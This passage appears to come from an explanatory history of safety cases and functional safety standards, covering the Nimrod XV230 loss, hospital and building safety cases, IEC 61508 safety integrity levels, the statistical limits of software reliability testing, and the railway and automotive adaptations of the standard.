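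In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that every operator produce a safety case, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. He thought the safety case was mainly for operators to satisfy themselves that their activities were safe, and secondarily for a regulator to approve. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the HSE.

An oil platform resembles a nuclear site in the ways that matter most for a safety case: it has a clear boundary, an operator who controls it, and engineers who can describe its equipment. The 1992 regulations also came with a regulator that could examine the safety cases and did not have to promote production.

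### Railways and defence

Railways adopted safety cases in 1994, when the government was breaking up British Rail and selling its parts. The company that controlled the track had to review and approve the cases of the companies running trains on it. This gave the companies a reason to exchange information about risks that involved more than one of them.

Within a few years Cullen was investigating the 1999 rail collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. He heard that safety cases had become bureaucratic and that companies often paid outside consultants to write them. An inspector told him this was "completely ineffective". Another witness said auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the railway, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

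Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) was extending safety cases to its own equipment. In 1996, a revised defence standard made them an essential part of buying equipment, and separate rules covered ships, vehicles and aircraft. Regulations in September 2002 required a safety case for every type of military aircraft, including those that had been flying for decades.

In civil aviation, by contrast, manufacturers, maintenance companies and airlines each justify the safety of their own part of the work, and regulators do not require a single safety case for the whole operation. The Military Aviation Authority considers this suitable for airlines because they operate in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may have to do new and dangerous jobs, so one operator needs to consider its design, maintenance and use together.

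### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 had been the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The fire was in a compartment that the crew could not reach and had no fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people aboard died.

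The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary, which traces the accident to three design decisions. Around 1969 the manufacturer installed a duct that carried very hot air through the compartment. Around 1979 it added a cooling system fed by the same duct, and around 1989 it added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

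Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a relief valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into the compartment, where the duct ignited it. A leaking fuel coupling was the second most likely source. If the fuel came from the valve, both the valve and the duct had worked as designed. An FMEA that examined each part separately could have missed the danger, because it came from the parts' positions relative to each other.

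The Nimrod's safety case should have found the hazard. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases from 2001, and the MOD team that managed the Nimrod did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. They finished the case in 2005, a year before the accident. The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in it that anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected.

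| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such equipment |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start engines | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight, for additional air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some sections had none |
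| Fuel couplings would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006 |

The safety case also did not identify the danger from the relief valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from it during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod, which according to the review should have been a "wake up call".

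Many of these errors arose from the way the three organisations produced the case. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73 on its list, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The MOD team had given the project to a fairly junior person with little supervision and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The MOD team later classified H73 as "tolerable".

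In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the handover took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. Few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew that the safety case existed. The full version was available at only one computer terminal, in a BAE Systems office.

Budget cuts made careful work harder. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut the cost of its work by 20% between 2000 and 2006 while being repeatedly reorganised. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. Before Challenger, NASA's managers had similarly concluded from the shuttle's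 safe returns that it was safe.

Haddon-Cave judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his judgement is plausible because aircrew and maintenance records could have exposed the errors in the table. The transfer failed here because the safety case described fire protection that did not exist, which gave people false confidence about the risk of fire.

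He nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the armed forces, with aircrew and engineers taking a major part. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that authors would not begin by assuming safety. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, reports that the MOD accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. But Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and the Military Aviation Authority still requires "safety cases".

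### What hospitals lacked

Three years after the Nimrod review, the Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of whether hospitals could use safety cases. Specialists had examined the literature on safety cases for cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, then discussed their findings with people from industry and healthcare. Sujan and colleagues drew on this work in their 2016 study. One of them, Tim Kelly, had helped establish GSN through his research at York, so their doubts about using safety cases in hospitals did not come from opposition to the method.

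An oil company can describe its platform and control what happens there, but a hospital patient's care may depend on several public and private organisations, as well as on drugs, devices and software from many manufacturers. No single owner can make a safety argument that covers all of it. The system is also harder to define. For example, the handover from a day team to a night team relies on conversations and habits that vary between wards and aren't recorded in any engineering drawing.

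Hospitals also lacked a regulator like the one for nuclear sites. Several bodies with overlapping duties oversaw the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Some checked compliance with standards, while others relied on inspections and figures for past harm. Sujan and colleagues thought inspectors would need training to question a safety argument.

Healthcare also had no agreed equivalent of ALARP. Hospitals listed their risks but did not normally have to show that they had reduced them to an acceptable level. Teams decided for themselves which risks to address and how far to reduce them. Two hospitals could therefore spend very different amounts on the same risk without having to explain why.

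Safety cases made more progress with medical products that resembled traditional engineering products. A 2004 report criticised the NHS's national computer programme for having no formal system for managing clinical safety. The NHS then required manufacturers and hospitals to produce safety cases for health software, using principles from the defence standard. The organisation in charge also recruited safety engineers from other industries to set up the scheme and train people.

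The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a similar approach with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body. From 2005 to 2009, it received more than 56,000 reports of harm or malfunction involving these pumps. In 2014 it issued guidance asking manufacturers for an assurance case, a broader form of safety case that can also cover properties other than safety. The FDA limited this to one type of device because it had no experience of judging such cases.

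Researchers who wrote a safety case for handovers between day and night teams used it to discuss risks and choose improvements, and did not set an acceptable level of risk. Sujan and colleagues recommend that a hospital start this way, describing its risks openly without having to prove that it is safe. Staff would need to trust that a regulator would not punish them for what they disclosed. The use of safety cases has gone further for health software and pumps, but by 2016 neither the NHS body nor the FDA had published figures on whether patients suffered less harm.

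### Tall buildings after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The British requirement for safety cases began to cover high-rise residential buildings in October 2023, according to AmSECT, an American society for specialists who run heart-lung machines. The people responsible for an occupied block must now assess the risks of fire and structural failure and explain how they control them.

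A building has a clearer boundary than a hospital service, and the law makes someone responsible for it. But many blocks are decades old and have been altered several times. Their owners may have to find out what earlier builders put inside the walls, much as the Nimrod team had to reconstruct the condition of an ageing aircraft. If owners rely on old drawings, they can repeat that team's mistake. Residents are also not trained operators, so an owner cannot assume they will keep fire doors shut or know how to respond to an alarm.

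### The dispute over confirmation bias

Leveson, who developed STPA, raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that asking engineers to prove a system safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. In her view, engineers doing a hazard analysis have to look for danger instead.

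The Nimrod safety case fits her description closely. It was written in the belief that the aircraft was safe, and its errors often made the aircraft look safer than it was. Haddon-Cave independently criticised military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. He also warned that GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, can impress readers without improving the argument.

Supporters of the method accept part of this criticism. Habli and colleagues reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only after finishing a design, but they consider confirmation bias a credible danger. ONR asks for a balanced case that identifies weaknesses, and treats a "good news culture" as a sign of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby go further with Assurance 2.0, which requires writers to look for reasons their own argument might be wrong.

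They call such a reason a defeater. In the solvent tank example, the owner may have replaced the switch since the last monthly test, so the test results no longer support the claim that it works. Or the factory's records may show an overflow last March, which directly contradicts the main claim. The owner has to show that the defeater is mistaken, or change the tank or the argument. Someone can also write a countercase, which is an argument that the tank will overflow, for example because one power cut would disable both the gauge and the switch.

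Bloomfield and Rushby also test whether each item of evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Suppose the switch has passed a year of monthly tests. If a reliable switch has a 95% chance of passing them all and an unreliable one has a 5% chance, the measure is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, which is strong support. If the tests were on the old switch, the results are equally likely whether or not the new one is reliable, and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high to numbers, because the question is useful even when nobody can estimate the probabilities well.

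A search for defeaters could have led the people preparing the Nimrod safety case to the leak records and to the crews who used the hot duct in flight. Such a search answers Leveson's objection in principle, because it makes looking for danger part of the argument for safety, but it depends on people who want to find problems and have the time and knowledge to do so. QinetiQ was already the independent adviser, and it approved reports it had not read. A notation or list of counter-arguments would have helped only if someone had been willing to read it and refuse to sign.

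### Evidence on outcomes

Researchers who propose safety cases for AI models often cite their long use in other industries, but those industries adopted them without relying on measured results. Sujan and colleagues found that they did so mainly because it seemed better to state the reasoning about safety than to leave it implicit. The review found case studies and reports of engineers' experience, but no good evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them.

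A 2006 evaluation of the HSE's rules for major chemical sites found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. On Britain's railways, serious train accidents per mile continued to fall after privatisation. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped, but so much else changed in those years that nobody can isolate their effect. A 2010 study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that the industry still considered safety cases the most effective approach despite poor implementation, which shows confidence in the method but not that it reduced harm.

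The evidence against safety cases is also limited. Regulators certify airliners without requiring safety cases, and airliners have extremely low accident rates, so an industry can be very safe without them. But airlines also have decades of operating experience and detailed technical rules, which a newer industry may lack. The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that a bad safety case can conceal danger, but one accident does not show how often this happens or how many accidents better cases have prevented.

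Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, such as detailed technical standards. They also want studies of how engineers use a safety case, and whether writing one leads them to change a design. A direct comparison would be difficult, because a company would have to pay for two safety programmes on the same system.

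## IEC 61508 turns plant protection into a standard for every industry (1981 to 2010)

While British regulators were extending the safety case, engineers in several countries were writing detailed rules for the electronics that protect a plant. Refineries had for years used computers to run their processes but relied on simpler devices to prevent accidents, such as relief valves that opened if the pressure rose too high, or circuits of electrical relays that stopped the pumps before a tank overflowed.

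Brazendale (1995) explains in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that companies wanted computers to do this work too because computers can check critical parts far more often than technicians can and give operators better information about the plant. Computers can also fail in so many ways that nobody can test them all.

### From a booklet to an international standard

In 1981 the HSE published a short booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, on how computer control would change industrial safety. In 1987 it published guidelines on programmable electronic systems, which are control and protection equipment that runs software. Companies responded by asking for a standard that would apply in any industry.

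Other countries were working on the same problem. In Germany, the technical inspection companies known as TÜV certified programmable controllers using a draft national standard, VDE 0801. Namur, an association of companies that use automation in process plants, wrote its own guideline. The Instrument Society of America was preparing a standard for process plants that closely matched the international draft but covered management in less detail.

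In 1985, the IEC set up a task group to consider whether one standard could serve every industry. The IEC published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the rest in 2000. Wilson and Black, who worked for the HSE and the oil company BP, recall in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (1997) that most of the disputes arose from different national laws on risk, different industry habits, and companies' fear of having to bring existing plants up to the new standard, rather than from technical questions. The committee often settled a dispute by choosing words that allowed several methods. Wilson and Black warn that these methods are not all equal and may not satisfy the law in every country.

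Some countries also objected to rules about management in a technical standard. The committee reworded these rules but kept them, because many failures begin before a system is built. The HSE had analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, and most seemed to have started with an inadequate specification. The sample was small, though Brazendale notes that studies of software had reached similar conclusions.

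Wilson and Black describe one such incident at a chemical plant. The computer controlling a reactor was programmed to leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred. It was also programmed to increase the flow of cooling water immediately after catalyst went into the reactor. A fault occurred just after the catalyst had gone in, so the computer left the flow unchanged. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped through a relief valve. The computer had followed its program, but the people who did the hazard analysis had missed this combination of events.

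The standard soon spread. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that IEC 61508 had replaced the HSE's guidelines and that suppliers were selling products certified to it. Bell's *Introduction to IEC 61508* (2005) said it was emerging as a key standard in many industries, while aerospace and the military followed separate paths. The IEC published a second edition in 2010. Voting on the final draft of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard's scope treats AI among the changes.

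### Equipment, risk and safety functions

An engineer using IEC 61508 begins with the "equipment under control", the machine or plant that does the useful work, such as a chemical reactor. The reactor and the control system that keeps it running normally create a risk. The engineer estimates how large that risk would be if nothing else protected people, then compares it with the tolerable level set by the company or the law. The company has to reduce the risk by the difference.

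Redesigning the plant may reduce the risk enough, for example by storing less of a dangerous chemical. Otherwise the engineer adds safety functions, which are actions, such as closing a valve, that bring or keep equipment in a safe state. The engineer specifies how reliable each function must be and what it must do, such as stop the feed to the reactor within two seconds if the temperature passes 180 °C. The detailed requirements of IEC 61508 apply only to electrical and electronic safety functions, but the engineer also counts the risk removed by relief valves, barriers and other measures.

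The standard favours separating protection from control. If one computer both ran the reactor and handled emergency shutdown, a single fault could cause an emergency and prevent the shutdown. Separation also lets the company keep the protection system small and apply the strictest rules only to that system.

Reliability is only part of what makes a safety function useful. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, points out that even a function that never fails leaves some risk, because there will be emergencies it cannot fully control. A safety function can also create a hazard. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, gives the example of a fire protection system that releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire.

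This model suits a process plant because the plant has a clear boundary and operators can usually make it safe by shutting it down. Wilson and Black note that safety functions requiring continuous control were rare in the process industry. An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by shutting it down, so industries with equipment like that have to adapt the model. The standard doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, which the IEC left to each country's law and policy.

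### Safety integrity levels

The standard grades the required reliability of a safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It has one scale for functions that plants call on no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| SIL | Dangerous failures when called on rarely | Dangerous failures in frequent or continuous use |
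|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The two scales agree at one demand a year. A function that fails once in 10,000 demands would then fail about once in 10,000 years. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so this is one failure in 100 million hours, the corresponding boundary on the other scale.

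Suppose a reactor overheats dangerously once every ten years and would explode each time if nothing stopped it. The company decides that it can tolerate one explosion every 20,000 years. The shutdown function can therefore fail in at most 10 / 20,000 of the emergencies, or 1 in 2,000. This is a failure probability of 0.0005, which falls within SIL 3.

If the reactor also has a relief valve that fails once in 100 emergencies, the shutdown function can fail in 0.00005 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.05 of emergencies, or 1 in 20, which is only SIL 1. This calculation assumes that no common-cause failure, such as a blocked pipe, disables both the valve and the shutdown function.

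A company might also try to lower the SIL by claiming that its control system rarely lets the reactor overheat. The 1995 draft limited such claims by requiring the company to assume at least one dangerous demand every ten years, unless it had developed the control system to the standard.

For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets its target. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks once in 100 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, it stays stuck for six months on average, so it is out of action 1/200 of the time, which is within SIL 2. With monthly tests, the figure is 1/2,400, which is within SIL 3. Engineers can also install a second valve or equipment that detects faults automatically. The draft also set requirements beyond this calculation. At SIL 4, for example, a protection system built with microprocessors had to keep working with two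 faults present.

### Why software strains the scheme

These measures do little about mistakes in software. All software failures are systematic, so a second computer running the same program will fail on the same inputs.

Companies can ask separate teams to write different versions of a program, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, review experiments in which this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

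Bishop (2005) writes in *SILs and Software* that the HSE introduced levels of safety integrity because engineers thought they could not assign probabilities to systematic failures. A level indicated how carefully a company should develop the software, and was used instead of a failure rate. The IEC later attached failure rates to the levels but kept their original use.

A safety function's SIL therefore determines how developers should write its software. At SIL 1, they need sound basic practices, including documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment. At higher levels, the standard recommends additional techniques or recommends the same ones more strongly. These include static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program matches its specification.

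Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find it odd that a SIL sets a reliability target for the whole safety function but nobody has to show that the software meets its share of that target. They know of very few cases of a company doing so to an assessor's satisfaction. At the higher levels, such cases are rare partly for mathematical reasons.

### The limit of testing

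Suppose a program in continuous use fails at an average rate of *r* times an hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rT*), where *e* is about 2.718. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* has to test for long enough that a program with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

*e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

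For 99% confidence, the assessor needs about 4.6 / *r* hours. The same reasoning applies to demands, so showing with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how much testing each SIL would need. The table gives their results for 95% confidence that a function meets the least demanding end of each level.

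| SIL | Demands without a failure | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Testing is practical for some safety functions that are rarely needed. The reactor's shutdown software, which is allowed to fail once in 2,000 demands, would have to pass 6,000 simulated emergencies. If each took ten minutes, the test would last about six weeks.

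The strictest SIL 4 target is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate it, the assessor would need 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Aviation regulators use a similar rate for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a reasonable target because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

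Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten the test. They considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. Running the test faster than real time can help with a system that receives one input a day, but it is little help with a flight-control computer, which already receives ten or more every second.

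Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs to project how reliability would improve as programmers removed each fault. Finding the last fault that must be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Common faults tend to appear early in testing, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

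They also reach a similar limit from a different starting point, that of an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing. They put the probability that it will run for another *u* hours without failing at *t* / (*t* + *u*). If *u* equals *t*, this is one half, so a billion hours without a failure gives only even odds of another billion. An engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million must have expected nearly as much before the test.

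### What the calculation assumes

The 3 / *r* rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, one run does not affect the next, and the testers notice every failure. It also assumes that the program receives the same mix of inputs in use as in the test. If the program fails or anyone changes it, the count normally restarts from zero.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that these assumptions are usually wrong for software. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the fault either, unless they ran on a 29 February.

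Ladkin and Littlewood defend the use of statistics but are almost as strict about the conditions for using them. In one case they describe, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors jammed the signals, and the software soon stopped working properly. A test record from places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

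They also consider a company that wants to use an existing operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million hours without a relevant failure, more than three times the figure in the table. They still reject the claim, because each run from start-up to shut-down has its own long sequence of inputs, and the company cannot realistically show that future runs will follow the same pattern.

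Ladkin and Littlewood think software failures can count as random because nobody knows when a triggering input will arrive, whereas Daniels and Tudor think the input pattern is rarely stable enough for the mathematics to work. Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that merely follows a standard in such a case may miss a chance to reduce risk. All of them would reject a claim of one failure in a billion hours based on ordinary testing alone.

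The calculation also leaves out everything an assessor knows apart from the test results. Other good evidence could reduce the testing needed, so it matters how far an assessor can trust the way a company developed its software.

### How engineers misuse the levels

Redmill warns that a SIL can lead people to trust the development process too much. A company that needs a SIL 3 system may follow the process for SIL 3 and conclude that it has built one. He credits this warning to two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees. Following the process gives an assessor evidence to examine, but it does not show that the system meets the failure rate required for SIL 3.

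Suppliers also attach SILs to individual products, as in "a SIL 3 pump", but safety depends on how a plant uses the pump. If one plant needs it to stop in an emergency and another needs it to keep running, a failure that stops the pump could be harmless in the first and dangerous in the second. For the same reason, a company cannot assume that software from one SIL 3 system will suit another. Someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The idea came from a British defence standard, which allowed such combinations only under strict conditions, including that the two be independent of each other.

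Suppliers had a commercial reason to label equipment with safety integrity levels (SILs). While the standard was still a draft, Wilson and Black expected that wider use of these levels would enlarge the market for graded equipment and lower its cost. But the 2010 edition states that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". It uses a separate term, "systematic capability", for components, and the third edition is meant to make the distinction clearer.

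Redmill also found that in Britain, a company that stops when it reaches its SIL target may have done less than the law requires. Engineers choose a SIL early in a project to bring the risk down to a tolerable level, but the ALARP test may require them to reduce it further. They cannot know what further reduction is practicable until they have compared designs and costs.

### What a development process can show

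Bishop found no technical basis for the link between the recommended techniques and the failure rates. One reason is that larger programs tend to contain more faults. If good commercial practice leaves three faults in every 1,000 lines of code, a 1,000-line program will have about three faults and a million-line program about 3,000. The same techniques can't be expected to give both programs the same failure rate.

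He uses a formula that relates the number of faults in a program to its failure rate. If a program has *N* faults, and engineers test it for *T* hours under realistic conditions and fix each fault when it first causes a failure, the expected failure rate afterwards is at most *N* / (*eT*). A fault that causes frequent failures will probably appear during the test, so any fault that remains is likely to cause failures only rarely. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in *T* hours.

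Bishop applied this to a real safety-related system with 200,000 lines of code, developed by the methods for SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a minimum average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The system later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This suggests that the estimate was cautious, but 3,000 hours is much too short to show that the software met SIL 1. Other safeguards made the whole system safe enough for its purpose.

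This is one project, but it shows that developers can follow the prescribed methods and still be unable to support a claim that they met the corresponding failure rate. Bishop also found a partial justification for the levels. With the same amount of testing, moving from SIL 1 to SIL 4 means reducing the expected number of dangerous faults by a factor of 1,000, so it makes sense to demand much more rigorous work. But nobody has shown that the recommended techniques achieve that reduction.

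A company's past success with a method is not enough to show that the method will succeed again. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed in the next is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the next project may be different and companies have seldom measured whether earlier ones met their targets.

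Aviation avoids claiming a failure rate for software. Its main guidance, DO-178C, also requires more rigorous development for more critical software, but Daniels and Tudor note that it warns engineers not to convert its levels of rigor into failure rates. The safety record of airliners is the best argument for relying on process evidence. The accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby traced to requirements suggest that rigorous development is good at producing software that meets its specification, but offers less protection when the specification is wrong. Wrong specifications were also the most common problem in the HSE's 34 incidents.

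## Railways and cars adapt IEC 61508 (1999 to 2022)

Committees in several industries adapted IEC 61508 to their own equipment. The table lists the best-known versions.

| Industry | Standard | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants | IEC 61511 | Adds rules for a plant's control system and its separate protection system |
| Nuclear power | IEC 61513 | Ranks functions by their importance to nuclear safety instead of by SIL |
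| Machinery | IEC 62061 | Drops SIL 4 and offers a way to score whether workers could avoid harm |
| Railways | EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 | Cover the overall process, the software, and electronic signalling with its safety case |
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Replaces SILs with four grades that depend partly on the driver |

IEC 61511 was the easiest transfer because most of the original ideas came from process plants. According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, many of the same people developed both standards, and IEC 61511 refers engineers to IEC 61508 for its rules on software. Process companies also already kept the system that runs a plant separate from the one that shuts it down.

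Adding safety functions also suits such plants. *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies* (Ladkin, 2013) gives the example of a pipe carrying hot or corrosive fluid. A company can clad the pipe to contain a burst or fit it with pressure sensors that close a valve.

Civil aviation kept its own standards. It had published software guidance in the early 1980s, long before IEC 61508. Embedded France's *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (2017) lists separate aviation documents for aircraft systems, safety analysis, software and electronic hardware. Engineers first analyse the aircraft, then pass safety requirements to the software developers, who follow DO-178C, which the FAA accepts as one way to satisfy its rules. Because this approval system already worked, aviation had little reason to replace it with one designed for plants that operators can shut down.

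### Railways and the logic of risk reduction

Railways could borrow more of IEC 61508, because a signalling system can usually make a train safe by stopping it. But a railway has no obvious equivalent of the chemical reactor as the equipment under control. Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, suggest treating the movement of trains as that equipment. Braking a speeding train then counts as risk reduction, while keeping trains to the timetable is mainly ordinary control. Automatic train control does both, which IEC 61508 allows if engineers apply its safety requirements to the parts of the control system that they rely on for safety.

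Fowler argued in *Functional Safety by Design* (2015) that following an industry's own standards could leave a design incomplete. He found that railway and air traffic standards concentrated on how safety equipment might fail and paid too little attention to how much risk it would remove when working. In some cases he considered them "wholly inadequate".

Fowler later used a busy road to explain the missing step. The traffic is the equipment under control, and the hazard is that vehicles and pedestrians are about to occupy the same piece of road. Engineers could separate them in time with a signal-controlled crossing, separate them in space with a footbridge, or send the traffic elsewhere. Engineers who begin by asking how often the crossing's lights will fail have skipped that choice.

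Suppose the road kills one pedestrian a year on average, and the council will tolerate one death every ten years. A crossing that never failed would prevent 80% of the deaths, because some people would still cross elsewhere. That leaves one death every five years, which is too many however reliable the lights are. In Fowler's scheme:

actual risk reduction = maximum reduction − loss when the function fails to operate − new risk when it operates wrongly

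If dead lights lead to 0.01 deaths a year and lights that wrongly signal people to cross lead to 0.02, the crossing prevents 0.80 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.77 deaths a year. An analysis of failures alone would cover the 0.03 deaths but miss the much larger problem of the 0.80 deaths the crossing is meant to prevent.

The 2015 criticism concerned the 1999 edition of EN 50126. The 2017 edition states that a company meeting the railway standards does not also have to show that it complies with IEC 61508. Fowler and Graebner found no evidence to justify this, but they did not compare the documents in detail and invited readers to correct them. They identified a real gap in reasoning but did not show that railways had more accidents because of it.

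Railway standards also treat people differently from equipment. Van Gulijk (2024) notes that European rules define a "technical system" as products and their documentation. The definition excludes operators and their actions, although developers do consider how people will interact with the equipment. Railways can partly compensate by selecting and training their drivers, which car makers cannot do.

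### What did not fit cars

Car makers used IEC 61508 directly until ISO published ISO 26262 in 2011. The first edition covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes, and the 2018 edition covers almost all road vehicles.

In a car, the same system often handles both control and protection. A brake controller slows the car in ordinary traffic and stops the wheels from locking in an emergency, so engineers cannot confine the strictest rules to a small, separate shutdown system. Ladkin describes a hazard that an added safety function may not fix, in which a driver's corrections and a control system's responses can amplify each other until the vehicle swings dangerously. To prevent this, engineers need to know which conditions cause it and how often drivers will meet them, but they usually know neither when they design the system. Ladkin considers the decision to derive transport standards from IEC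 61508 administrative, with no basis in engineering science.

Cars are also mass-produced. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the standard's target for random hardware failures at the strictest grade as ten per billion hours. For a million cars each driven 300 hours a year, that allows three dangerous failures a year. Schildbach says these are targets for the development process, and that finished systems do far better.

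Large fleets make some evidence easier to collect. To reuse a part at the strictest grade as "proven in use", a company has to show fewer than one incident in a billion hours. By the 3 / *r* rule, this takes 3 billion hours without an incident, which those million cars would accumulate in ten years. But few car electronics go unchanged for that long, so the early evidence may no longer apply.

A plant owner usually analyses one installation, while a car maker assembles parts from suppliers who buy chips and software from other companies. A chip supplier may not know which car its chip will go into, and the car maker may not know how the chip works internally. ISO 26262 therefore has rules for passing safety requirements between companies.

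The largest change was that ISO's grades account for the driver's ability to respond to a failure. For example, if cruise control stops working, the driver can press the accelerator, and if it speeds the car up unexpectedly, the driver can brake.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers using ISO 26262 list the ways a function could malfunction and consider each one in different driving situations. They then give each combination three scores:

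- Severity runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from 0 for a situation that almost never arises to 4 for a very frequent one.
- Controllability runs from 0 if people can generally avoid the harm to 3 if they would find it difficult or impossible. It mainly concerns an average driver, but can include passengers and people nearby.

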